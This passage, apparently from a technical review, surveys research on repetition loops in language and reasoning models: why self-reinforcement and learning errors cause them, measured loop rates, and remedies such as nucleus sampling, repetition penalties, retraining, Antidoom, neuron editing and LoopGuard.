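Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement more closely. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and collected 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. They repeated each sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in each new copy. They could then compare, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". Because they supplied the copies themselves, they could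 attribute any change in probability to the repetition.

- After a single copy, more than 90 percent of tokens were more probable than they had been the first time.
- The probability rose almost steadily with further copies and then levelled off.
- Sentences that were more probable at the start rose faster and levelled off at a higher value.

The third result helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, since greedy decoding tends to produce the kind of sentence that self-reinforcement affects most.

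### Repetition in the training data

Self-reinforcement is puzzling because people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia articles that Xu and colleagues used, only about 0.02 percent of sentences repeated the one before. But people do repeat words and phrases, often for good reasons, such as when an article about generals has to keep using the word "general".

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested whether this ordinary repetition leads to loops. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how many word pairs were repeated, divided them into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text and amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

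The repetitive texts might also have differed in other ways, such as subject, so in a second experiment the researchers used whole datasets but randomly blocked the model's attention to repeated words during training. This kept the model from relying on earlier occurrences of a word to predict later ones. For comparison, they trained other models with the same number of random words blocked. The table shows the percentage of word pairs in the models' greedy output that had already appeared in the same text.

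| Training | Wikipedia | Legal texts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% |
| Random words blocked | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
| Repeated words blocked | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Human text, for comparison | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

This is good evidence that learning from repeated words causes much of the repetition in the output. However, the models trained with repeated words blocked were worse at predicting human text. Li and colleagues found a likely reason when they hid earlier occurrences of words from an ordinary GPT-2 model. The probability of topic-related words fell noticeably, while that of grammatical words and stock phrases hardly changed. Copying from the context evidently helps a model stay on topic, but it can also produce a loop.

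In the OPT family of models, repetition fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and then changed little, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses, could have a larger effect. It reduced the share of repeated word pairs in Llama 2's output from 47.8 to 15.1 percent. But the share rose to 54.1 percent when the researchers built the tuning data from Wikipedia text, which was more repetitive, so the benefit depended on the content of the tuning data.

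Loops became less severe as models grew and instruction-tuning data improved, but they returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues suggest this is because reasoning traces contain so much backtracking and restatement.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, or 7,200 answers per model, and limited each answer to 30,000 tokens. The table shows how often the models looped at temperature 0.

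| Model | Parameters | Answers with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 43% |
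| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 45% |

Within each family that came in several sizes, smaller models looped more. The OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning that their developers trained them on its reasoning traces. A model that had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than QwQ-32B does, but the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 model looped in 30 percent of its answers, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

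Harder problems also led to more loops, except in the two Phi-4 models. For each model, the researchers picked the 20 easiest and 20 hardest problems according to its accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared how often it looped on them at temperature 0. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51 percent of its answers to hard problems and 13 percent of those to easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems because they often got stuck after reaching an answer, repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

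All nine models looped less as the temperature rose, and loops largely disappeared at the higher settings, but the students' answers were still considerably longer than the teacher's. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports a similar effect of sampling in failed attempts at the 2025 problems. It defines a loop more broadly, as returning repeatedly to a line of reasoning that the model had already found to be wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 83 percent of its failed attempts with greedy decoding and 48 percent with top-p sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 52 and 38 percent.

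### Why a hard step can lead to a loop

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that errors in learning cause loops. In one, the model cannot work out which step would make progress, but it can easily take a step that returns it to where it started, such as restating a known fact.

Suppose that, at one point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and restates a fact 30 percent of the time. Greedy decoding from the teacher would always choose the correct step. But the correct step depends on the problem, and the student cannot distinguish it from four other possible steps. Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives the probabilities that such a student learns.

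Let *p* be the probability that the teacher takes the easy step, and *n* the number of hard steps that the student cannot tell apart, all equally common in the training data. If the student gives the easy step probability *q*₀ and the hard steps probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, its average training loss is

−*p* log *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*)/*n*) × (log *q*₁ + … + log *q*ₙ).

Training is meant to minimize this loss. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the minimum is at *q*₀ = *p* and (1 − *p*)/*n* for each hard step. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the easy step keeps its probability of 0.30, while each hard step gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore chooses the easy step, which returns the model to the same decision, where it chooses the easy step again.

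Whether the student loops under greedy decoding depends on how many hard steps it confuses. If it confuses two, each would get a probability of 0.35 and the student would move forward, but if it confuses three, each would get 0.23 and it would loop.

The same numbers show the effects and limits of changing the temperature. The table assumes the probabilities stay the same each time the model returns to the decision.

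| Temperature | Chance of taking the easy step | Average number of easy steps before a hard one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No limit |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |

A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop, but when it takes a hard step, that step is still correct only a fifth of the time.

### The star-graph experiment

Pipis and colleagues tested this explanation on a small artificial task in which they knew exactly which steps made progress. The model had to write a route from a starting point to a goal in a star graph, which is a network of points with a hub and several spokes. The main version had five spokes, each four steps long, and a separate starting point connected to the hub. The prompt listed the connections in random order and named a goal at the end of one spoke.

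The only hard step for the model is choosing a spoke at the hub. It could find the right one by tracing the connections back from the goal, but Bachmann and Nagarajan had already shown that transformers trained to predict the next token fail to learn this. They learn to follow a spoke but choose which one at random.

The researchers trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on two million example walks. At each point, the walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3, so the choice at the hub matches the example above.

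With greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of tests, although picking a spoke at random would succeed in 20 percent. At temperature 0.2, it went back from the hub about six times on average, fairly close to the simple calculation's figure of nine. Higher temperatures shortened the loops but raised accuracy only to about 20 percent.

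The example walks never went down a wrong spoke, so the model had not learned to try another after a mistake. When the researchers added such detours to the training data, accuracy at temperature 1 rose to 72 percent. The average route was still 67 tokens long, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

Two further tests support the explanation. The same network learned to choose correctly and hardly ever looped when the spokes were only two steps long. The researchers then trained smaller networks on a slightly harder version of this easier task. With greedy decoding, a 12-layer network never went back from the hub, a two-layer network did so 10 times on average, and a one-layer network 53 times. Limited capacity can therefore cause loops in a task that a larger network can learn.

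### Small errors that persist

The other proposed cause does not require a hard decision. Pipis and colleagues changed the example walks so that they chose a spoke at random and returned to the hub if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give each of the five spokes a 20 percent probability. The trained model came close, but it slightly favoured some spokes, and usually the same ones each time it returned to the hub. With greedy decoding, it therefore went down the same wrong spoke repeatedly.

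Between consecutive visits, the most probable spoke stayed the same 80 percent of the time, and the second most probable stayed the same 60 percent of the time. Self-reinforcement may explain the first figure, since the model had just chosen that spoke. But greedy decoding never chose the second most probable spoke, so at least part of the preference must have come from what the model had learned.

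Because these errors were small, raising the temperature worked much better than it did for the hard decision. Accuracy was 44 percent with greedy decoding and about 99 percent at every higher temperature tested. At temperature 1, the model's routes were also as short as those of a perfect learner.

The star-graph figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The researchers retrained the affected models after learning of an error in their training code, but their main conclusions did not change.

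### The same patterns in real reasoning

The steps in a real reasoning trace aren't marked as correct or circular, so the cause of a loop is harder to identify. Pipis and colleagues compared the smaller OpenThinker3 model, the student, with its teacher by having both continue the same unfinished trace. On the problem about pairing letters, they cut the student's trace just before its final loop. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, while none of the teacher's did.

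They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check each one for an idea that would help solve the problem. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations but in only one of the student's. This agrees with the first explanation, that the student gives too little probability to steps that make progress.

On the problem about eight-digit numbers, the student kept running into the same contradiction. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, it found the mistake every time and reached the correct answer. But when it took over later, after the student had repeated its reasoning and entered another loop, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations got stuck too. Evidently, a confused context can cause even a model that rarely loops to do so. These two problems illustrate the proposed causes but are too few to show how common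 each one is.

### Why loops are hard to leave

In both traces, the probability of the most likely token rose towards 1 after the final loop began, as expected from self-reinforcement.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this effect by adding faulty walks to the star-graph training data. One walk in every thousand only circled between the start and the hub. These examples hardly changed how the model began a walk. But once it had circled several times, its context resembled the faulty walks, and the probability of circling again rose towards 1. When the training data had no detours, adding the faulty walks raised the average number of returns at temperature 0.2 from 6 to 34. A small amount of highly repetitive text in a language model's training data could have a similar effect.

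In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) studied how temperature affects the chance of leaving a loop in GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of older open models. This chance depends mainly on the gap, Δ, between the scores of the repeated token and its closest competitor. At temperature *T*, the competitor is *e*^(−Δ/*T*) times as likely as the repeated token. If Δ stays the same and the chance of leaving is small, the model leaves the loop about once in *N* tokens on average when *T* = Δ/ln *N*. For a gap of 6, this temperature is 1.3 when *N* is 100, 0.87 when it is 1,000 and 0.65 when it is 10,000.

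Self-reinforcement widens the gap at first, but Farid found that it eventually levels off, so a model that samples from all tokens will probably leave the loop if it can write for long enough. Larger models needed a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop. This is compatible with Pipis and colleagues' finding that larger models loop less, because entering a loop and leaving it are different events.

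In practice, a model may reach its output limit before it leaves a loop. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) points out that, within a fixed number of tokens, a very small chance of leaving at each repetition has much the same effect as a lock. If the chance is 1 percent, a model has a 37 percent chance of still being in the loop after 100 repetitions. If it is 0.01 percent, the figure is 99 percent. Top-p sampling can reduce the chance of leaving to zero. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, a repeated token with a probability of 0.96 is the only one the model can sample.

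### Number loops and statement loops

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test called LoopBench from tasks that tend to cause loops. It has 700 problems of seven kinds. Three kinds involve long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about who is telling the truth, logical paradoxes and finding paths through a grid. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

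The researchers distinguished number loops, in which digits repeat far beyond the precision requested, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. They ran the open models at temperature 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, and the closed models, available only through their makers' services, at default settings. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Type | Number loops | Statement loops |
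|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B | Open, reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | Open, reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Open, reasoning | 24.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open, reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Open, no instruction tuning | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Open, instruction-tuned | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed, reasoning on | 5.0% | 0.3% |
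| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Number loops occurred in every kind of model and persisted even at temperature 1. They often begin when a calculation produces a run of identical digits, such as 0.0000, which self-reinforcement can then extend. Statement loops were rare in models without reasoning and much more common in some reasoning models, which fits the idea that models learn circular steps from reasoning traces.

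Larger distilled Qwen models looped less in both Pipis and colleagues' study and Duan and colleagues' study. On LoopBench, these models' combined loop rate fell from 62 percent at 7 billion parameters to 56 percent at 14 billion and 50 percent at 32 billion. The newer Qwen3 models had rates of 27 to 31 percent regardless of size. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size overall, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Size probably matters among models with similar training, but differences in training can hide its effect in a broader comparison.

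Decoding settings and tasks also make a large difference. Pipis and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model looped in 49 percent of its answers to AIME problems at temperature 0. Duan and colleagues found loops in only 7 percent of its answers to the 2025 AIME problems with their settings, although the two studies also defined loops differently.

Outside mathematics, structured text seems especially prone to repetition loops. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* reports that Qwen3-4B looped in 21 percent of its responses to prompts for structured output and in none of its responses to prompts for prose, while Llama 3.1 8B looped in 16 and 7 percent, respectively. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), models trained to reason before reviewing stories failed to complete 4,007 reviews. The reasoning trace contained loops in 3,551 of these failures, and about 96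 percent of the loops occurred in three list-like sections.

### Ideas repeat before words

A model can repeat itself in substance for some time before its wording starts to repeat. Duan and colleagues recorded a model's internal state for each sentence and sorted the states into 200 groups. Before the text looped, the states were already cycling through the same groups, although the wording of the sentences still differed. Many of these sentences expressed doubt or began another attempt, with words such as "Wait", "But" and "Maybe".

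Attention to words such as "Wait" also increased just before the loops began. Duan and colleagues conclude that this attention drives statement loops, but their comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal traces does not establish that. A model that is stuck will write "Wait" more often, so the words could be a symptom of being stuck rather than a cause of the loops. Removing the words or reducing the attention to them would be a better test.

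Some outputs loop without ever repeating text exactly. Lazaridis and colleagues describe a 31-billion-parameter model that generated thousands of tokens about the title of one television episode. At one point it wrote "I am looping" and a plan to list the titles correctly, but it kept revising them. Such failures were common when the larger models in that study were given difficult factual questions, but counts of exact loops don't include them.

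Because the internal state changes before the wording repeats, Duan and colleagues tried to predict statement loops in advance. Their method works as follows:

1. A classifier gives each sentence a score, *x*, based on the model's internal state. A higher score means that the state looks more like a loop.
2. The program subtracts the average score of normal text, *r*, and adds the result to a running total, *S*. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero, so the new value is max(0, *S* + *x* − *r*).
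3. If the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, the program raises an alarm.

If *r* is −1 and four sentences score −1.2, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the running total after each is 0, 0.5, 1.9 and 3.7. The total changes little after one unusual sentence but rises quickly over a series of them.

Across eight open models, the method caught 64 to 76 percent of statement loops, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the text began to repeat. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal outputs, which would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contained loops, then even at the lowest false-alarm rate the method would correctly predict 37 loops and raise 228 false alarms. A warning could justify a closer check, but stopping the output at every warning would interrupt many normal outputs.

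### Copying from a long prompt

Reasoning models also repeat their prompts. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, gave seven models arithmetic problems whose facts were scattered through irrelevant text. They measured what share of the three-token sequences in each reasoning trace also appeared in the prompt. As the prompts grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, this share rose for all seven. It went from 20.0 to 29.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which copied the least, and from 41.5 to 70.8 percent for Qwen-3.5-Plus.

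Part of the increase could be coincidence, because a longer prompt contains more short sequences for the trace to match. Coincidence is much less likely with longer sequences. At 64,000 tokens, 52.7 percent of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's traces came from the prompt, so the model was copying whole passages.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was less accurate when it copied more of the prompt. When less than 40 percent of the ten-token sequences in its trace came from the prompt, the model answered 55 to 64 percent of problems correctly and used about 21,000 tokens. Above that level, accuracy fell to 11 percent and then to zero, while the traces grew to more than 58,000 tokens. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern among problems with the same number of steps, so harder problems alone don't explain it. Copying could still be a result of confusion as well as a cause. Correct answers also came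 with more copying of relevant facts and less copying of irrelevant text.

### What open models can show about closed ones

Most of these experiments need open models because researchers have to set the temperature, read the whole reasoning trace, see the probability of each token and sometimes record the network's internal state. Companies with closed models often restrict this access. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores the temperature a user sends, so outsiders cannot repeat Pipis and colleagues' temperature experiment on it.

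The mechanisms are more likely than the loop rates to apply to closed models. Self-reinforcement appears in models of very different ages and sizes, and closed models are also trained to predict human text, which is full of useful repetition. Pipis and colleagues argue that hard decisions could also cause loops in models trained by reinforcement learning, because that training resembles learning from the model's own best attempts. They have not tested this directly, but the version of Phi-4 with a little reinforcement learning looped about as often as the version without it.

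Loop rates depend heavily on model size, training and settings. Many of the open models that looped most were small models distilled from larger ones, and researchers often ran them at temperature 0, against their developers' advice. LoopBench tested some closed models directly, and they looped less than most of the open reasoning models. Different decoding settings may explain part of that gap, and companies may also stop or repair loops before users see them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had loop rates of about 5 percent on tasks chosen to cause loops, but both are well behind the current models, so those rates are a poor guide to how often closed models loop now.

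## Trials of remedies for loops

Trying a remedy for loops also gives evidence about what causes them. If a change stops the loops and the model then finishes its task, the change probably removed a cause of the failure. If the model stops looping but fails in another way, the loop was at least partly a symptom of another problem.

### Nucleus sampling

Holtzman and colleagues introduced the top-p rule under the name nucleus sampling. They wanted to sample while excluding the thousands of improbable tokens, for which a model's probability estimates are least reliable. If unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 1 percent at each step, sampling picks one about every 100 tokens.

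The method keeps the smallest set of tokens, *S*, whose total probability exceeds a threshold *p*. It then divides the probability of each token in *S* by the total for *S* and sets every other token's probability to zero. In the "So long and thanks for" example, a threshold of 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your", whose probabilities add up to 0.92, and rescales them to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

Top-k sampling, an older rule, keeps a fixed number of candidate tokens whether the model assigns most of the probability to one token or spreads it over many. According to *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021), nucleus sampling produces less degenerate text than either top-k or unrestricted sampling.

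Xu and colleagues measured the effect on their 750-million-parameter Wikipedia model. With greedy decoding, 44.2 percent of the four-word sequences in its 100-word continuations were repeats. Nucleus sampling from the same model, at a threshold of 0.9, reduced this to 1.4 percent, close to the 1.1 percent in human text. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling helps because sampled sentences are less probable to begin with, so self-reinforcement affects them less, and because a random choice can interrupt a repeat before it becomes a loop.

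Nucleus sampling does not prevent every loop. Lazaridis and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 4 models with a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.7, and the smallest model still looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. Nucleus sampling can even sustain a loop, because it excludes every other token when the repeated token's probability alone reaches the top-p threshold.

### The repetition penalty

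*CTRL* (2019), a paper about a language model of that name, introduced a more direct remedy. Its developers wanted to keep near-greedy decoding, because sampling can replace a correct factual answer with a wrong one. They therefore lowered the scores of tokens that the model had already written:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*x*<sub>i</sub> / (*T* × *I*<sub>i</sub>)) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*x*<sub>j</sub> / (*T* × *I*<sub>j</sub>))

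Here *x* is a token's score, *T* is the temperature, and *I* is the penalty θ for tokens already in the text and 1 for all others. The developers recommended a θ of about 1.2. The table shows the effect on the four candidates at temperature 1 if "all" has already appeared.

| Penalty | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
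| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Greedy decoding still picks "all" at 1.2 but switches to "the" at 1.5. The switch comes at 1.33, the ratio of the two scores.

Because the penalty divides a token's score, it lowers high scores more than low ones. With a penalty of 1.2, a score of 20 falls by 3.3, making the token 28 times less likely relative to its competitors, while a score of 2 falls by only 0.33, making it 1.4 times less likely. Adding 10 to every score would leave the original probabilities unchanged but make the same penalty much harsher. The penalty is also the same whether a token has appeared once or 50 times, and it applies equally to a pointless sentence and to a word the text needs.

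Lazaridis and colleagues showed that a repetition penalty can damage computer code. They asked two Gemma 4 models for a long Rust program, 30 times at each of three penalties, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. At 1.00 and 1.15, the model called E4B wrote sound code every time. At 1.30, 22 of its 30 programs ran to the limit, and their syntax got worse as they went on. A long Rust program has to use the command "writeln!" many times to print lines. After the penalty had lowered that command's score, the model wrote "writable!" instead, which doesn't exist. The penalty also garbled refusals, changing "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

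The larger 31-billion-parameter model wrote clean code at all three settings. The test used a single prompt, so it shows that a penalty of 1.30 can ruin code but not how often it does.

A milder penalty can reduce loops and improve overall accuracy. In August 2026, jiguack, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported a trial in *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora* that tested Qwen3.5-9B on 153 competition mathematics problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. A penalty of 1.10 lowered the loop rate from 48 to 12 percent and raised accuracy from 56 to 63 percent. It corrected 21 wrong answers but made 10 right answers wrong. This is one person's work, and in an earlier version, 70 of the 100 test problems had also supplied training data. Jiguack withdrew those results and repeated the measurements on problems that had not.

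### Early attempts to retrain the model

By April 2025, leading chat models had largely stopped needing a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding, according to *LZ Penalty* (2025), which credits better training. Researchers had been trying to train repetition out of models since 2019, when Welleck and others proposed unlikelihood training. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) gives their formula for the loss at each step:

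−log *P*(correct token) − α × Σ<sub>c</sub> log(1 − *P*(c))

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalizes unwanted tokens *c*, such as those that have already appeared, and α sets the weight of this penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.9 adds 2.3.

Xu and colleagues found that this training reduced repetition without removing self-reinforcement. A stronger version, which also penalised repeats in whole texts the model generated, cut repeated four-word sequences to 7.6 percent, but the resulting text usually had little to do with the prompt.

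They therefore trained the model on artificial loops. Their program took a sentence from the training data, repeated it until it filled 1,536 tokens, and applied this loss to each token of each copy:

−log(1 − |*P*<sub>n</sub> − λ × *P*<sub>n−1</sub>|)

*P*<sub>n</sub> is the token's probability in copy *n*, and the loss is lowest when *P*<sub>n</sub> equals λ times the token's probability in the previous copy. With λ at 0.5, a probability of 0.8 in one copy should fall to 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. Half of the training steps used ordinary text so that the model would not lose useful repetition. After training, self-reinforcement reversed, and the token's probability dropped quickly as copies accumulated. The model also became slightly better at predicting human text.

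The model still repeated itself far more than people do. Li and colleagues later tested the same method and found a much smaller benefit. Both studies used Wikipedia text and greedy decoding. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were repeats.

| Training | Xu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 32.6% |
| Unlikelihood | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| *Straight to the Gradient* | 23.0% | 4.4% |
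| Artificial loops | 22.0% | 28.3% |
| Repetition dropout | Not tested | 2.1% |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The *Straight to the Gradient* method favours tokens that have not yet appeared. The studies disagree about this method and about artificial loops, which may be because they used different networks, prompts and output lengths. Neither ranking is likely to hold for every model.

Li and colleagues blocked attention to repeated words during training, a method they call repetition dropout. It raised the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words among which a model is choosing, so lower is better. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 22.0 to 28.3, while blocking the same number of random words raised it only to 23.5. Perplexity also rose with the share of repeats blocked.

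Li and colleagues argue that the earlier methods all worked by weakening what a model learns from repeated words. To test this, they applied the *Straight to the Gradient* penalty only to words that were repeats, 19 percent of the total. Repeated word pairs made up 17.5 percent of the output, compared with 12.5 percent under the full method and 23.0 percent when they applied the penalty to a random 19 percent of words. This supports their argument, but the full method worked best, so repeated words don't account for all of its effect.

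### Antidoom

Companies have since begun to train reasoning models to avoid loops. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, published in January 2026, describes one approach. The company generated six answers to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the best answer to a bad one, using a looping answer as the bad one if any of the six looped. It then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated sequences. The loop rate fell from 15.0 percent to 4.3 percent after the first stage and to 0.4 percent after the second.

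In July 2026, Liquid AI published Antidoom, a method that takes less compute. It changes the model's token probabilities at a single position in each loop, such as the sentence "The keeper lit the lamp at dusk" repeated many times.

1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, at a low temperature.
2. A detector finds the loop and marks the first token of the first repeat, here the second "The". Everything before that token was still sound.
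3. The program collects up to 20 other tokens that the model considered probable at that point, such as "In" or "Ships", and discards fragments and punctuation.
4. It evens out the examples, because a few words start many of the loops. In an early checkpoint (a saved, unfinished version) of the 2.6-billion-parameter LFM2.5 model, "the" began 11 percent of them, "So" 5 percent and "Wait" 3 percent. Suppressing these words too strongly would damage ordinary reasoning.
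5. Training raises the scores of the alternatives above the score of the marked token. An extra term in the loss holds the scores of all other tokens close to their old values.
6. Training stops early, typically when the alternatives win in 35 percent of the examples.

The training step comes from *Antislop*, a method for removing phrases that models overuse. Collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight processors, and training took another one or two hours on a single processor.

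On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the loop rate of the early checkpoint fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent. The rate for Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another company, fell from 22.9 to 1 percent under greedy decoding. Test scores rose for both models. Liquid AI attributes the higher scores entirely to the reduction in loops, since the examples contain no new mathematics or code.

Before the training, the early checkpoint scored better as the temperature rose. After it, both models scored best at low temperatures and worse near temperature 1. The higher temperature had apparently helped the early checkpoint mainly by reducing loops, rather than by helping it explore more ideas.

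These results come from the method's own developer, but Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3.5-4B. On 400 new prompts, Antidoom's detector flagged 181 outputs before training and none afterwards, and the model kept its accuracy on seven general tests. When they trained it for a full pass through the examples instead of stopping early, 26 loops remained and six of the seven scores dropped sharply. On Gemma 4 E4B, the procedure produced only 2,080 examples, and the number of loops stayed at 18 in 96 outputs.

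Of the 181 outputs that had looped, 68 now ended naturally and 113 still ran to the token limit. Some of those 113 may have been sound answers that needed more tokens, but a loop rate of zero still doesn't mean that the model finishes its answers.

Antidoom may also need several rounds, because other tokens can start loops once the first ones no longer do. This suggests that the token at the start of a loop often only marks where the model had no better continuation.

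### Editing neurons

In their main experiment, Lazaridis and colleagues changed the network directly, without training. They gave four Gemma 4 models eight requests for lists, such as the episodes of a television series or the original 151 Pokémon. They distinguished tight loops, which repeat a short phrase exactly, from soft loops, in which the numbering continues but every entry is the same.

To find neurons to edit, they took an output that had looped and estimated how the probability of the loop's next token would change without each neuron. A neuron is a small unit in the network whose output is a single number, *a*. The estimate is

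−Σ *a* × ∂log *P*(loop token)/∂*a*,

added up over the positions in the text. A negative result marks a neuron that supports the loop. The researchers then edited the top candidates and generated complete answers to see which edits worked.

In the smallest model, E2B, switching off the three strongest neurons reduced loops from 13 to 4 in 128 outputs. Reversing the sign of one neuron, so that it counteracted the loop, reduced them to zero. The other models needed different edits. The 26-billion-parameter model consists largely of "experts", groups of neurons that it switches on selectively, so the researchers disabled experts instead.

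They had chosen the edits using these same outputs, so they retested the edits with new random seeds, four reworded prompts and two new lists.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 original outputs | Loops in 96 new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | 1 reversed, 1 strengthened | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons off | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
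| 31B | 1,062 neurons off | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

Further testing did not confirm the single-neuron result. The edit fixed five of the six new loops but caused three others, and fewer outputs ended naturally. The two-neuron edit did better on loops but made some lists less complete. The evidence is strongest for E4B and for 31B with reasoning on, where the chosen edit beat all five random edits of the same size. For 26B, it did no better than the random edits.

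All the loops in the new test came from reworded versions of the original prompts, so the test gives little information about other tasks. When the researchers analysed several loops from the same model, they got very different rankings of neurons, which is evidence against each model having one fixed mechanism for looping.

### Removing the loop from the context

*LoopGuard* changes what the model can attend to without changing its weights. A model stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a loop, attention concentrates on the repeated text at the end. Some systems save memory by deleting the cache entries that receive the least attention, which worsens the loop because it keeps the repeated text and removes the rest of the context.

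LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three signs: few distinct tokens, high compressibility, and a run of steps with the top token's probability above 0.9. If it finds at least two and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache before the model continues. It keeps the first 32 tokens, which hold the start of the instructions, along with a sparse sample of the earlier text and a little of the recent text.

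The developers tested LoopGuard on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, with greedy decoding and prompts built to cause loops. Between 93.5 and 100 percent of outputs looped with an ordinary full cache, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 percent with LoopGuard. The timing of the deletions mattered. When parts of the cache were deleted throughout the output, 80 percent of outputs still looped, and relying on the probability sign alone left 35 percent looping. On a separate test of questions that require facts from several documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6 and the full cache 50.5, so the deletions did not seem to harm ordinary work.

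This is good evidence that repeated text in the context keeps a loop going, since the weights and the decoding rule stayed the same. The size of the improvement is less certain. An output counted as a loop only if it came within 20 tokens of the 2,500-token limit, so one that repeated itself for a while and then ended would not count. LoopGuard also used the same thresholds for distinct tokens and compressibility as the test that scored it. It intervened almost five times per output on average, so the models kept returning to repetition.

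### Whether the cause remains

The table brings together the main results. The loop rates come from different tests and do not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Effect on repetition | Side effects | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | Choice of token | Repeated sequences 44.2% → 1.4% | Can lock a strong loop in place | 750M Wikipedia model |
| Repetition penalty | Token scores | Loops 48% → 12% at 1.10 | Spoils some right answers; ruined code at 1.30 | Qwen3.5-9B; Gemma 4 for code |
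| Unlikelihood training | Training loss | Repeated sequences 44.2% → 28.3% | Self-reinforcement remains | Wikipedia models |
| Artificial loops | Training data and loss | 44.2% → 22.0%; 32.6% → 28.3% in a retest | No loss in prediction found | Wikipedia models |
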